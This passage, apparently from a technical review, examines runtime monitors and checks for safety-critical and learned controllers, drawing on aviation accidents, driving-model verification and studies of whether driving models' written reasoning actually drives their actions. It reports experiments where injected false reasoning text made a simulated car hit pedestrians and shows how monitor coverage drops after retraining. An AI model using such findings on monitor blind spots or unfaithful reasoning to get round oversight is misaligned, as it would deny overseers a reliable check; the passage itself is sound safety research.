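The proof shows that the code matches the rule, but the rule itself may be wrong or missing. Daian and colleagues discuss a Jeep Cherokee that two security researchers took over remotely, which led to a recall of 1.4 million cars. Part of the attack relied on sending the car new firmware over the air. The designers had intended drivers to start updates from the dashboard display, but nothing enforced this. A one-line assertion could have blocked this part of the attack, but only if someone had thought to write it beforehand. The prototype let manufacturers add rules to cars they had already sold.

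An engineer might check a learned model's outputs with assertions, such as that two detected lorries never occupy the same space or that the two edges of a lane never cross. Every correct output satisfies these rules, so breaking one is strong evidence of an error. But a wrong output can also satisfy every rule. For example, if the model misses every obstacle, its empty list passes the lorry check.

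### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

A learned component is most likely to fail on inputs unlike its training data. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, and they build detectors that give each input a score for how unusual it is. One common method uses the list of numbers, z, into which a network converts an image before it produces an answer. Let μ be the average of z over the training images, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers vary around that average. The score is

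D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

This score is a squared distance from the average in which a deviation counts for more if the training images varied little in that direction. The network already computes z, so the check adds little computation. Engineers score ordinary images held out of training and set the alarm threshold at, for example, the value that 1% of those scores exceed.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is troublesome in continuous use. At ten images a second, it produces a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Suppose one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the detector flags 95% of those. In a million images, it will flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and about 10,000 ordinary ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. Many correct alarms would also be useless, because unfamiliar objects,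 such as an oddly painted van, are often not dangerous.

The detector also misses errors that the network makes on ordinary scenes, because nothing about the input is unusual. It can also miss an unusual scene if the network ignores the feature that makes it unusual. For example, if the network converts an image of a white trailer into almost the same numbers as an image of bright sky, the score will be low and the detector will not raise an alarm. A detector that works from the raw image avoids this second problem but may respond to irrelevant changes, such as a different time of day. A published detection rate therefore applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar input that the testers chose.

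### The 737 MAX and its second sensor

Aviation provides the most thoroughly investigated examples of component checks. None of the aircraft described here had a learned controller, but their sensors can fail in ways that would also mislead one.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea shortly after takeoff from Jakarta. An automatic function called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the engines were larger and further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed the aircraft's handling when the nose was high. When a sensor reported that the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the aircraft, was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees to lower the nose.

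The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation, the left sensor differed from the right by a constant amount, about 21 degrees, from the moment the aircraft accelerated for take-off until the recording ended. Comparing the two could have revealed the fault while the aircraft was still on the runway.

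The aircraft was supposed to make such a comparison. Boeing required a warning, AOA DISAGREE, to appear on the pilots' displays whenever the two sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds in flight. But the software supplied to Boeing activated the warning only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About 20% of airlines had bought it, and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020.

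With working software, the AOA DISAGREE warning would have appeared about ten seconds after take-off, over a minute before MCAS first acted. It might not have saved the flight, because the pilots soon had other warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the procedure for AOA DISAGREE required no action. Together, the pilots raised the nose with the electric trim at least 34 times, while MCAS or the related automatic trim lowered it at least 26 times. If the false reading persisted, MCAS could act again five seconds after a pilot released the trim switch.

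The warning might have mattered more on the previous day's flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta. The same 21-degree difference was present throughout that flight, and MCAS lowered the nose repeatedly until the crew switched off the electric trim. They landed safely. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that investigators found that, without the warning, nobody could document the miscalibrated sensor for the maintenance staff.

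#### What the other checks would have found

The aircraft's computers tested the sensors' electrical circuits. According to the American regulator's review of the redesigned aircraft (FAA, 2020), such a test can detect a broken or shorted wire, but not a bent vane or a miscalibrated sensor. These faults leave the electrical signal normal, so the computer marks the wrong value as valid. On Flight 610, the wrong value came from a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated.

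| Check | Result for the faulty sensor |
|---|---|
| Electrical circuit test | Passes, because the wiring works |
| Rate limit on the reading | Passes, because the error is constant |
| Calibration test after installation | Finds the fault if mechanics do it correctly |
| Warning at a difference of 10 degrees | Detects it soon after take-off |
| Disabling MCAS at a difference of 5.5 degrees | Prevents MCAS from acting on the false reading |

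The calibration test was already in the maintenance manual, but investigators could not determine whether anyone had performed it properly. Boeing added the check in the last row after a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. If the sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software now disables MCAS for the rest of the flight, turns on a warning light and records a fault for mechanics. The FAA says the threshold allows for manufacturing tolerances and for normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage.

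If the difference is smaller than that, the software selects the middle of three values: the two current readings and its own previous output. Suppose a healthy sensor reads a steady 3 degrees while a faulty one swings between 0 and 6. Once the output reaches 3, it stays there, because two of the three values are then always 3. The method therefore removes small oscillations, but a constant error of 5 degrees can still affect the output.

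Boeing also limited the damage from errors that both checks miss. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it cannot move the tail further than the pilots can counteract with the control column. Comparing two sensors takes only one subtraction, but the FAA spent more than 60,000 hours over 22 months reviewing all the changes.

### The faulty spike filter at Learmonth

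A check is itself a component and can contain a fault. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet near Learmonth in Western Australia when it suddenly pitched down. The movement threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling and injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously.

ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigation, traced the accident to how the flight control computers filtered their data. Three units measured the aircraft's angle of attack. Normally, the computers compared all three values and used the average of the first two. If one of those two deviated significantly from the other values, they ignored both and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds.

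The filter worked well for a single spike, a brief burst of wrong data. But one unit had begun to send many spikes, and the filter could not handle two that were 1.2 seconds apart. The second arrived just as the stored value expired, and the false angle reached the flight controls. Averaging offers little protection then. If the true angle is 2 degrees and one of three units reports 50, averaging that reading with a correct one gives 26 degrees, while the middle value of all three is still 2.

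The spikes probably arose when the unit's processor labelled the value of one quantity as another, so that an altitude, for instance, could be labelled as an angle. The unit's self-tests were not designed to detect this and let the wrong values through as valid. Investigators knew of only three such malfunctions in 128 million hours of operation, and only this one had led to a dive in 28 million flight hours.

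Peer review, simulation and testing in the early 1990s all missed the flaw because the designers had not fully considered frequent spikes. The filter probably did what they intended, which did not include coping with this pattern. According to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, the redesigned version is unaffected by wrong data from any one unit. Requiring this is better than listing known spike patterns because it also covers patterns nobody has thought of. Discussing the same accident, Littlewood and Rushby note that the Airbus flight control system had diverse software to protect against design faults, but the spike filter had no diverse backup, so a single mistake in it could affect the whole aircraft.

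### When the requirements are wrong

The Learmonth accident supports a general objection to component checks. Littlewood and Rushby argue that monitoring critical software against its own requirements is unlikely to achieve much. Carefully developed software usually meets its requirements, so the monitor will rarely find anything. The remaining faults are often in the requirements, and the monitor would repeat them. Some dangers also arise only when components interact, even though each behaves as specified.

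The main example is the Airbus A340 G-VATL, whose engines ran short of fuel in 2005. *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (Barnett, 2007), the official British investigation, shows that component checks had already reported problems several times. The crew of the previous flight had reset both fuel computers. Each computer failed again before departure from Hong Kong, and the pilots reset both successfully. A fault message flickered as the aircraft taxied, and another appeared shortly after take-off, but this time the reset did not work.

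After that, the pilots received no fuel warnings for about 11 hours, until one engine lost power. A second engine began to fail a few minutes later but recovered when the pilots opened valves that connected the tanks. The warning computer ignored the separate low-fuel warning because one fuel computer still seemed to work. This mistake is much like trusting a heartbeat signal. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, recorded that the aircraft still had 22,960 kg of fuel when it landed in Amsterdam.

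In a recommendation reproduced in the CAA's *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report*, the investigators asked the American regulator to require low-fuel warnings that are independent of the systems that control and measure the fuel. Such a warning would have helped on G-VATL, but only once the tanks were nearly empty.

The 737 MAX only partly supports the objection. MCAS met its specification, which let it act on a single sensor, so a check against its requirements would have found nothing. The missing AOA DISAGREE warning is a counterexample, because the software violated a correct requirement. A simple component test also works for the miscalibrated sensor, since physical parts wear out, break and come back from repair with faults. Littlewood and Rushby's argument concerns software developed to a high standard, and it is much weaker for sensors.

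### Which properties to check in a learned component

A perception network does not reliably meet even obvious requirements, such as detecting a lorry in the road, so simple checks have many errors to catch. Although nobody can specify exactly which pixels show a lorry, a check can still test partial requirements, such as that lorries do not vanish or travel at 500 km/h. These requirements come from physics rather than from the network's developers, so they are less likely to reflect the developers' mistakes.

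The second part of the objection still applies, because the training data serve as an unwritten requirement. Suppose the people who labelled the images were told to mark only vehicles standing on their wheels, so they left overturned lorries unmarked. The network would learn to ignore those lorries. It would still score well on test images labelled under the same instructions, and a detector for unfamiliar inputs might raise no alarm, because the training data did contain overturned lorries. Both checks would rely on the same mistaken idea of an obstacle as the network.

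It is therefore safer to base the check on what the rest of the machine needs. A braking controller needs to know the distance to anything solid in its path, and it can tolerate only a limited overestimate. This requirement covers overturned lorries even if nobody thought of them, and engineers can test it with a lidar or radar that does not depend on the labels. The lidar monitor of Bansal and colleagues, for example, looks for solid objects of any type. Littlewood and Rushby similarly prefer to monitor conditions that must always hold, such as a safe distribution of fuel, rather than a component's intended tasks. A monitor for such a condition provides protection if the safety case is wrong, though it is redundant if the safety case is sound.

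How accurate a check must be depends on what happens when it raises an alarm. A false fuel warning takes pilots a few minutes to troubleshoot, so Littlewood and Rushby accept a modest level of confidence for that monitor. Where a false alarm would have serious consequences, they suggest that the probability of a fault that causes one should be about one in a million. They would relax this to about one in 1,000 if tests showed that even a faulty monitor would rarely raise a false alarm. A detector for unfamiliar images with a 1% false-alarm rate could not meet either standard, so an engineer might use it to save images for later study and use a distance check to trigger emergency braking.

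## Does splitting a controller into parts make its failures visible?

A check on the distance to an obstacle needs that distance as an input, but an end-to-end controller may never produce it. A split design for driving, usually called a modular design or pipeline, passes readable results between four programs. Perception locates a lorry, prediction estimates where it will be in a few seconds, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control operates the brakes and steering. Any of these programs may be a neural network.

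### What the readable results make possible

Suppose a car with a pipeline controller stops 1 metre short of a lorry instead of the required 3. The log records a perception estimate of 31 metres when the true distance was 27, although the perception module's contract allows an error of at most 2 metres. Engineers can replay the event in simulation with the correct distance. If the simulated car stops at least 3 metres short, the perception error explains the failure. If it still stops too close, there is a second fault later in the pipeline.

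The replay works because the planner has no other information about the lorry. Engineers can also change the images they feed to an end-to-end controller, or record the numbers inside it. But those numbers have no agreed meaning, so nobody can say which was wrong.

Splitting a controller into parts does not prevent failures. The test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a modular system. Splitting also does not guarantee that somebody is to blame for a failure. If the perception program is allowed to be wrong by 2 metres but the planner is designed for an error of at most 1 metre, the car can crash even though both programs work as their developers promised.

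### How contracts fit together

*Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) shows how to avoid such gaps for two common functions. Adaptive cruise control sets the car's acceleration and must keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Lane keeping sets the curvature of the car's path and must stay within 2 metres of the middle of the lane.

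Neither function can keep its guarantee alone. If the car enters a bend too fast, no steering command will hold it in the lane. Cruise control, for its part, cannot choose a safe speed for a bend without some limit on how sharply the car will turn. The link between them is the grip of the tyres:

v ≤ √(gμ/κ),

where v is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity, μ the friction between tyres and road, and κ the curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the bend. With the study's value of 0.8 for μ, the limits are:

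| Curvature (per metre) | Radius of the bend | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 167 m | 130 km/h |
| 0.06 | 17 m | 41 km/h |
| 0.15 | 6.7 m | 26 km/h |

Cruise control assumes that the curvature stays within its permitted range, and guarantees that the speed stays below the limit for the current curvature. Lane keeping assumes that the speed stays within its permitted range, and guarantees the car's position in the lane. Because each function relies on the other, Nenchev and colleagues avoid circular reasoning by verifying cruise control for every permitted curvature and lane keeping for every permitted speed. They then prove that, within the limits of the model, two controllers are safe together if each passes separately.

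To verify one controller, they first compute a safe set: the states from which at least one permitted command can always keep the car within its limits. This set resembles the recoverable states in a Simplex design but does not depend on a particular fallback. Cruise control needs 10 such sets for different curvatures, and lane keeping needs 13 for different speeds. A software tool then searches for any state in the safe set from which the controller's own command would take the car out of it. If no such state exists, the car stays in the set forever, so the tool only has to check one step ahead.

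The team tested seven controllers, and only two passed as first configured. Those two had an advantage because they plan several steps ahead with the same model and limits that the verification uses. A third, for lane keeping, passed after the team changed one tuning constant. The cruise controllers that failed, including a small neural network, did not brake hard enough when the vehicle ahead braked sharply at close range. Each verification took between 2.5 and 21 minutes on an ordinary workstation.

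The proof covers less than the phrase "safe together" suggests. Nenchev and colleagues assume perfect perception and, for simplicity, look only one step ahead. They note that without a longer preview, the speed limit makes the car overcautious. A car braking at 4 m/s², the limit in the study, needs 147 metres to slow from 130 to 41 km/h, so it has to know about a tight bend well in advance.

### Adding up the breaches

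Contracts also give a simple way to combine failure rates. Suppose perception, planning and control each breach their contract on at most 0.1% of occasions. Then

P(at least one breach) ≤ 0.1% + 0.1% + 0.1% = 0.3%.

This holds whether or not the breaches are independent. The total can reach 0.3% if they never coincide, and is at most 0.1% if they always do. The rates add because one faulty part can make the whole pipeline fail. With a separate monitor, however, an accident requires the controller and the monitor to fail at the same time.

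The meaning of 0.3% depends on what counts as an occasion. If an occasion is a whole journey, at most about one journey in 333 has a breach. If it is one cycle of a program that runs ten times a second, a breach could happen every 33 seconds on average.

The sum limits the accident rate only if no accident can happen while every part meets its contract. The contracts for cruise control and lane keeping fail this condition because they do not cover, for example, a pedestrian who steps off the pavement. A contract's assumptions about conditions outside the controller can also fail. If the perception contract guarantees accurate distances only with a clean lens, a muddy lens can cause a crash without any part breaching its contract. Engineers therefore have to add the probability that such an assumption fails to the sum, and search for hazards that no contract covers.

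### Proofs about small networks

Splitting a controller into parts lets engineers see which part failed, but if that part is a neural network, they still cannot interpret it. One remedy is to prove facts about the network. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system that supplied the fallback in the F-16 simulations of Mehmood and colleagues. Its developers had stored its advice in a very large table, and 45 small networks were a compact replacement for it. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

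In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about such a network for every input in a given range. Each hidden neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if not. Once we fix which of the two cases applies to every neuron, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and standard methods can determine whether any input in the range makes the statement false. With 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰, so Reluplex splits a neuron into its two cases only when it cannot settle the question otherwise.

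It proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, within a stated range, and approaching. It found inputs that broke some of the other rules, and ran out of time on some. These proofs cover single pieces of advice in encounters between two aircraft. They do not show that aircraft following the advice will stay apart, and in the F-16 simulations such networks sometimes failed to keep them apart.

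The learned cruise controller that Nenchev and colleagues tested is smaller still, with three inputs, 30 hidden neurons and 151 adjustable numbers. Their general software checker could not finish within its one-hour limit, so they checked the surrounding code with a tiny stand-in network and used Marabou, a specialised verifier, on the real one. Marabou found a dangerous case in about a minute. Having few inputs makes checking much easier, because 30 neurons that can each be on or off have about a billion combinations, but at most 4,526 of them can occur with three inputs.

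*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA, has 10 billion parameters. Its inputs include camera images. Verifiers can handle image networks much larger than ACAS Xu's, but they usually prove only a narrow claim, such as that slight changes to one particular picture don't change the network's answer, and this provides little assurance about other pictures.

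### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Engineers can also replace the network with a readable decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The questions might include whether the lorry is closer than 43 metres and whether the car is going faster than 10 m/s. Engineers can make a tree by recording what a trained network does in many situations and fitting the tree to the recording. But the tree's action will sometimes differ from the network's, which takes the machine into situations that the recording does not cover, where the tree's errors grow.

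VIPER, a method Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, corrects for this. It lets the tree control the machine, records what the network would have done in the situations the tree reached, and fits a new tree to the enlarged recording. It gives more weight to situations in which the worst action is much worse than the best. The researchers proved that one tree produced this way never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong, and that another keeps a pole balanced on a cart.

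The proof applies only to the decision tree, so the machine has to run the tree. If it runs the original network instead, the tree is only a summary of that network, and the proof may not hold where the two differ. The tree's questions must also mean something to a reader, as "Is the lorry closer than 43 metres?" does and "Is pixel 4,017 brighter than 0.6?" does not. A tree that drives a car therefore needs a perception program to supply the distances, and reading the tree does not check that program.

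### Does the written reasoning drive the car?

A large network can instead output something readable before it decides, such as a list of named concepts like "red light" or "lorry ahead". If the part that chooses the action receives only this list, engineers can correct the list and replay the decision, as in a pipeline. Many recent driving models write sentences rather than lists, such as "The car will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing."

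Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, separate reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its action. Let o be what the model observes, z₁ its description of the scene, z₂ its justification, z₃ the manoeuvre it names, and a the action. In their strictest version of faithfulness,

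p(a, z₁, z₂, z₃ | o) = p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃).

If the part of a driving model that outputs the path receives only text, the images affect the action only through that text. If somebody overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car has to turn right. Existing models are not built this way. The part of Alpamayo that outputs the path receives the images as well as the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes models whose path does not explicitly depend on the text, partly because writing out the reasoning is too slow for real-time driving.

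#### Rewriting the text

The direct test is to replace the text and see whether the car drives differently. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this in a driving simulator. With the model ORION, the words matched the driving over 74 to 100% of the distance, depending on the situation, but their meaning hardly mattered. Text taken from a moment when ORION braked shortened its three-second planned path by an average of 0.437 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and the word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.846 metres.

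Alpamayo 1.5's words, by contrast, often matched its driving less well, but false text changed the driving in the expected direction. On an empty road, text about a car ahead left the vehicle 20.1 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues then placed obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text saying that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs, and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. The researchers treat the sizes of these effects as upper bounds because Alpamayo learned from real roads, and the unfamiliar simulator images probably weakened its vision.

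In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect on recordings of real driving. After they subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording, changes in meaning moved Alpamayo 1.5's path 14 to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. They call this weak, but blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison. The most effective rewrite moved the end of the path about 2 metres more than a harmless rewording did, which could put a car in the next lane.

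For ORION and another model, AutoVLA, changing the meaning of the text had about 3% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while deleting the text or replacing it with dots had about 16%. These two models depend more on having some text than on its meaning.

#### Agreement is not dependence

AutoVLA shows why comparing words with actions is not enough. In 187 of the 202 scenes where its text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side, but rewriting the text had little effect on the path. The same images probably produce both the text and the path, so the two agree without one causing the other.

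For Alpamayo 1.5, the path ended on the announced side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as expected by chance. This may overstate the mismatch, because Manalu and colleagues judged the side by where the path ended, and a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up on the right. Yu and colleagues judged manoeuvres against the road and found contradictions in 26 of 100 cases with the same model.

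Better driving does not imply better reasoning either. In 200 samples from the Alpamayo models, Foutter and colleagues found that further training often improved the path while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked ten driving models and three general ones which objects in a scene affected the car, and what would be different if those objects changed. The best model got 70.6% right and four did worse than chance. These scores did not correlate with the accuracy of the models' paths, though a sample of so few models could miss a moderate correlation.

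#### Using contradictions as an alarm

Text that does not fully explain the driving may still be useful for a check. Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5 and first judged the text alone. A third of the texts were unreliable, usually because they described something the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Text about following another vehicle was reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but text about changing lanes was reliable in only 16 of 42.

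Of the 100 paths with reliable texts, 26 contradicted the text. Seven of those 26 were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74. An alarm that went off at every contradiction would have caught seven of the nine unsafe paths, but it would also have gone off for 19 safe ones. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so these rates don't apply to ordinary driving.

The automatic monitor uses a language model to compare the text with the path. It worked better when it also received the path's position relative to the lane, because otherwise a car following a bend can appear to be changing lanes. But the monitor is far too complex for anyone to argue that it may be free of faults. Also, people did the first step of removing the unreliable texts, which a car would have to do for itself.

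Nguyen and colleagues argue that the text can explain a crash only if it controls the car, but then a false sentence can cause a crash. They suggest catching false statements before they reach the path planner, or limiting how much the text can influence safety-critical decisions.

Training can bring text and action closer together. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a model for text that was consistent with the images, the model's earlier steps and the path it chose. Its faithfulness score was 4% higher than with the best existing training for agreement and 18% higher than with training on path accuracy alone. In artificially altered scenes, it also responded 1.6 times as much as a leading model. However, the score measures consistency, and the researchers acknowledge that a model can write perfectly consistent text while computing the action in some other way.

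### The dispute over end-to-end training

Advocates of end-to-end training argue that every hand-made interface discards information. If perception passes on only the lorry's position and speed, the planner receives no information about the driver having just opened the door. Small errors can also grow from one part to the next. If perception places a vehicle half a metre too far forward in one image and half a metre too far back in another taken a tenth of a second later, a speed calculated from those positions will be wrong by 10 m/s. And if engineers train perception for its own test score, an error about a distant parked car may count as much as one about the lorry ahead. Training the whole controller at once adjusts every part to improve the driving.

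Nguyen and colleagues, at Uber's autonomous-vehicle laboratory, argue for fully integrated models on the basis of performance. They write that designs combining a language model with a separate driving network outperform the driving network alone, but still generalise less well than models in other areas of robotics. They also want limits on what the reasoning in an integrated model can do, so they do not treat better performance as an answer to the safety problem.

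The argument for modular designs is that developers need to locate a failure to show that they have fixed it. Suppose a car hits an overturned lorry. With a modular pipeline, the developer can show that the perception module missed the lorry, retrain that module, test it on a thousand overturned lorries and leave the planner unchanged. With an end-to-end controller, the developer can show that the retrained model stops in the recorded scene, but not what else has changed. Nenchev, who worked at BMW during the study, and his colleagues stress the same advantage for software updates. If a manufacturer changes only the cruise control, engineers need to verify only that function and its interaction with lane keeping.

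But tracing the failure to perception does not explain why the network missed the lorry or what else it will miss. Zheng and colleagues, who favour explicit interfaces, accept that perception errors inevitably carry over into the readable description of the scene. They would use that description as a place to apply checks, without assuming it is accurate.

Hybrid designs are meant to combine both advantages. Some production cars run two driving systems in parallel, and a developer can train a pipeline as a whole while it still outputs readable distances. But if the planner also receives the network's internal numbers, correcting the distance in a replay may no longer change the decision. The readable output then has the same weakness as ORION's sentences. Engineers can test for this by altering the distance and checking whether the planned braking changes.

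Crash statistics cannot settle the dispute, because companies with different designs also use different sensors, maps and operating areas. In a controlled comparison reported by Manalu and colleagues, Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without written reasoning and found that planning could remain strong without it. This is evidence against the claim that readable steps improve driving, but it doesn't test whether they help engineers find faults. A fair test of the two designs would use the same sensors and training data, change only the interfaces, and measure both the number of crashes and the share of failures that engineers could trace and correct without causing new ones.

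## Does a monitor still protect after the controller is retrained?

Engineers who trace a failure to a learned component usually correct it by retraining, and the new version then needs a new safety assessment. A monitor seems to offer a way around most of that work. Nobody retrains the monitor, so its coverage, once measured, might hold for every later version of the controller. The accident rate would then be

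accident rate = hazard rate × (1 − coverage),

and after each update engineers would only have to measure the hazard rate again.

This would save a lot of testing. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its cars have at most one accident in 10 million miles. A direct test would take 30 million miles without an accident, by the formula for clean records, n ≈ 3/F. Alternatively, the manufacturer could test the controller and the monitor separately. It would take 30,000 miles without a hazard to show that the controller causes at most one hazard in 10,000 miles, and 3,000 simulated hazards without a miss to show that the monitor misses at most one hazard in 1,000. Each result has 95% confidence, so the two together have at least 90%.

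In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) describe the reasoning that a monitor's coverage stays the same after the controller is retrained, and call it illusory. Coverage depends on which hazards the controller causes, and retraining changes those hazards.

### Why coverage depends on the controller

The theory predates the interest in learned controllers. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, analyse systems in which one program does the work and a simpler one checks the results. In their example, a program should calculate sin x for x between 0 and 2, to within 5%. A simple checker can raise an alarm at any output above 1, because no sine exceeds 1. If the only wrong output from a faulty version of the program is 1.3, the checker's coverage is 100%, because it catches every error. If another version's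 only error is to return 0.5 where the answer is 0.84, the same checker catches nothing and its coverage is 0%.

A braking monitor has the same weakness. Suppose it averts 90% of the hazards in which the controller brakes too late, but only 20% of those in which the controller swerves. These are invented figures for three versions of a controller, per million miles:

| Version | Late braking | Swerving | Coverage | Accidents |
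|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 76% | 24 |
| First retraining | 20 | 20 | 55% | 18 |
| Second retraining | 20 | 30 | 48% | 26 |

The first retraining removes 60 hazards, all of a kind that the monitor handled well. Accidents fall to 18, rather than the 9.6 expected if the monitor's coverage had stayed at 76%. The second version still causes only half as many hazards as the original but has more accidents, because swerving has become more common.

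Let hₖ be the rate of hazards of kind k and cₖ the share of them that the monitor averts. The accident rate is the sum of hₖ(1 − cₖ) over all kinds. If each cₖ stays the same and retraining makes no kind of hazard more frequent, the accident rate cannot rise, even if the monitor averts a smaller share of hazards overall.

### Five stages of one driving network

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their controller was an end-to-end network trained by reinforcement learning. The monitor had its own lidar and used no machine learning. It compared two consecutive scans to estimate the relative speed of objects ahead and braked when an object came within the braking distance.

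The team saved the network at five stages of its training and tested each stage in the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

At each stage, the controller first drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The team then replayed the recorded actions and let the monitor brake only in the last 2 seconds before a crash, or about 28 metres at the car's top speed of 50 km/h. With the monitor on for the whole drive, an early false alarm could have distorted the measurement by slowing the car so that it never met the hazard.

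In the lightest traffic, the results were:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

The attractive argument holds between stages 1 and 2, where coverage stayed the same and crashes fell by almost half with or without the monitor. It fails between stages 2 and 5, because coverage fell by a quarter. The controller alone improved by 42%, but crashes with the monitor rose slightly, from 0.154 to 0.174 per km averaged over the four levels of traffic. Anyone who assumed that coverage had not changed since stage 2 would have predicted 0.107 per km, which is 39% too low.

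In the lightest traffic, the crashes that the monitor averted fell with training from 0.38 per km to 0.165, while those it did not avert rose from 0.120 to 0.125. With twice as many vehicles, the controller alone crashed 26% less at stage 5 than at stage 2, but the crashes that the monitor could not avert rose by 18%. Training had mostly removed failures that the monitor handled well, which explains the lower coverage, but it had also added some that the monitor handled badly, which explains the extra crashes. Terrosi and colleagues do not break the crashes down by type, so it is unclear what the added failures were. A monitor that watches objects ahead would plausibly do worst when the car drifts sideways into something.

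Every version was still safer with the monitor than without it. At stage 5 in the lightest traffic, the monitor prevented more than half of the crashes, so the result does not justify removing it.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

Even at stage 5, the simulated car crashed about every 3.4 km without the monitor and every 8 km with it. Terrosi and colleagues chose such an immature controller because it crashes often enough for the crashes to be counted, and they don't expect their figures to apply to real cars. They claim only to have shown that the effect exists, so a safety argument cannot assume it is absent.

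The team trained one network once and gives no confidence intervals, so the increase from 0.120 to 0.125 could be chance. The increases at the other three traffic levels are larger, between 14% and 18%, but all four results come from the same network and monitor on the same routes, so they are not four independent tests. The team found no earlier study of the question, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a car driven by a well-trained network.

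Under this design, the monitor also could not cause a crash, because its brakes were disabled until the last 2 seconds. In the lightest traffic, it raised a false alarm in at least 0.5% of time steps. At ten steps a second, that is about three steps a minute, though one long alert may account for several of them. Braking at each alert would make a real car hard to use and sometimes dangerous.

The false alarm rate also depended on the controller. In the two settings with extra vehicles, it doubled from 0.4% at stage 1 to 0.8% at stage 5. Terrosi and colleagues point out that a better controller could also make the car less safe by learning bold manoeuvres that it can complete safely but that prompt the monitor to brake dangerously.

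#### What has to be tested again

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must test the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller. This removes most of the savings. Showing that the monitor misses at most one hazard in 1,000 takes 3,000 hazards, and the new controller now has to cause them. If it causes one every 10,000 miles, it has to drive 30 million miles, as many as in the direct test. Simulation can supply those miles more cheaply, but only if the controller fails in the simulator in the same ways as on the road.

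Engineers could instead create hazards deliberately, for example by placing stationary lorries in front of the simulated car. Popov and Strigini discuss the software equivalent, fault injection, in which testers insert faults and count how many of the resulting errors the checker detects. The count is a good estimate only if the inserted faults resemble real ones. A monitor may stop the car for all 3,000 lorries and still miss most of the hazards that a retrained controller causes by swerving.

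Old test results keep some value. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, present a conservative statistical method for using an older system's failure history to assess its successor. But even when confidence that a new controller is better than the old one is justified, confidence that the whole car is better may not be, as was the case at stage 5.

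### Guarantees that hold for any controller

A guarantee can still hold after the controller changes if it never depended on what the controller proposes. Wan and colleagues, whose draft preprint contains proofs but no experiments, start with a common type of monitor whose guarantee does depend on the proposals. It tests each proposed action separately and accepts an unsafe one 5% of the time. After a rejection, many planners propose another action.

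If every proposal is unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k proposals gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ.

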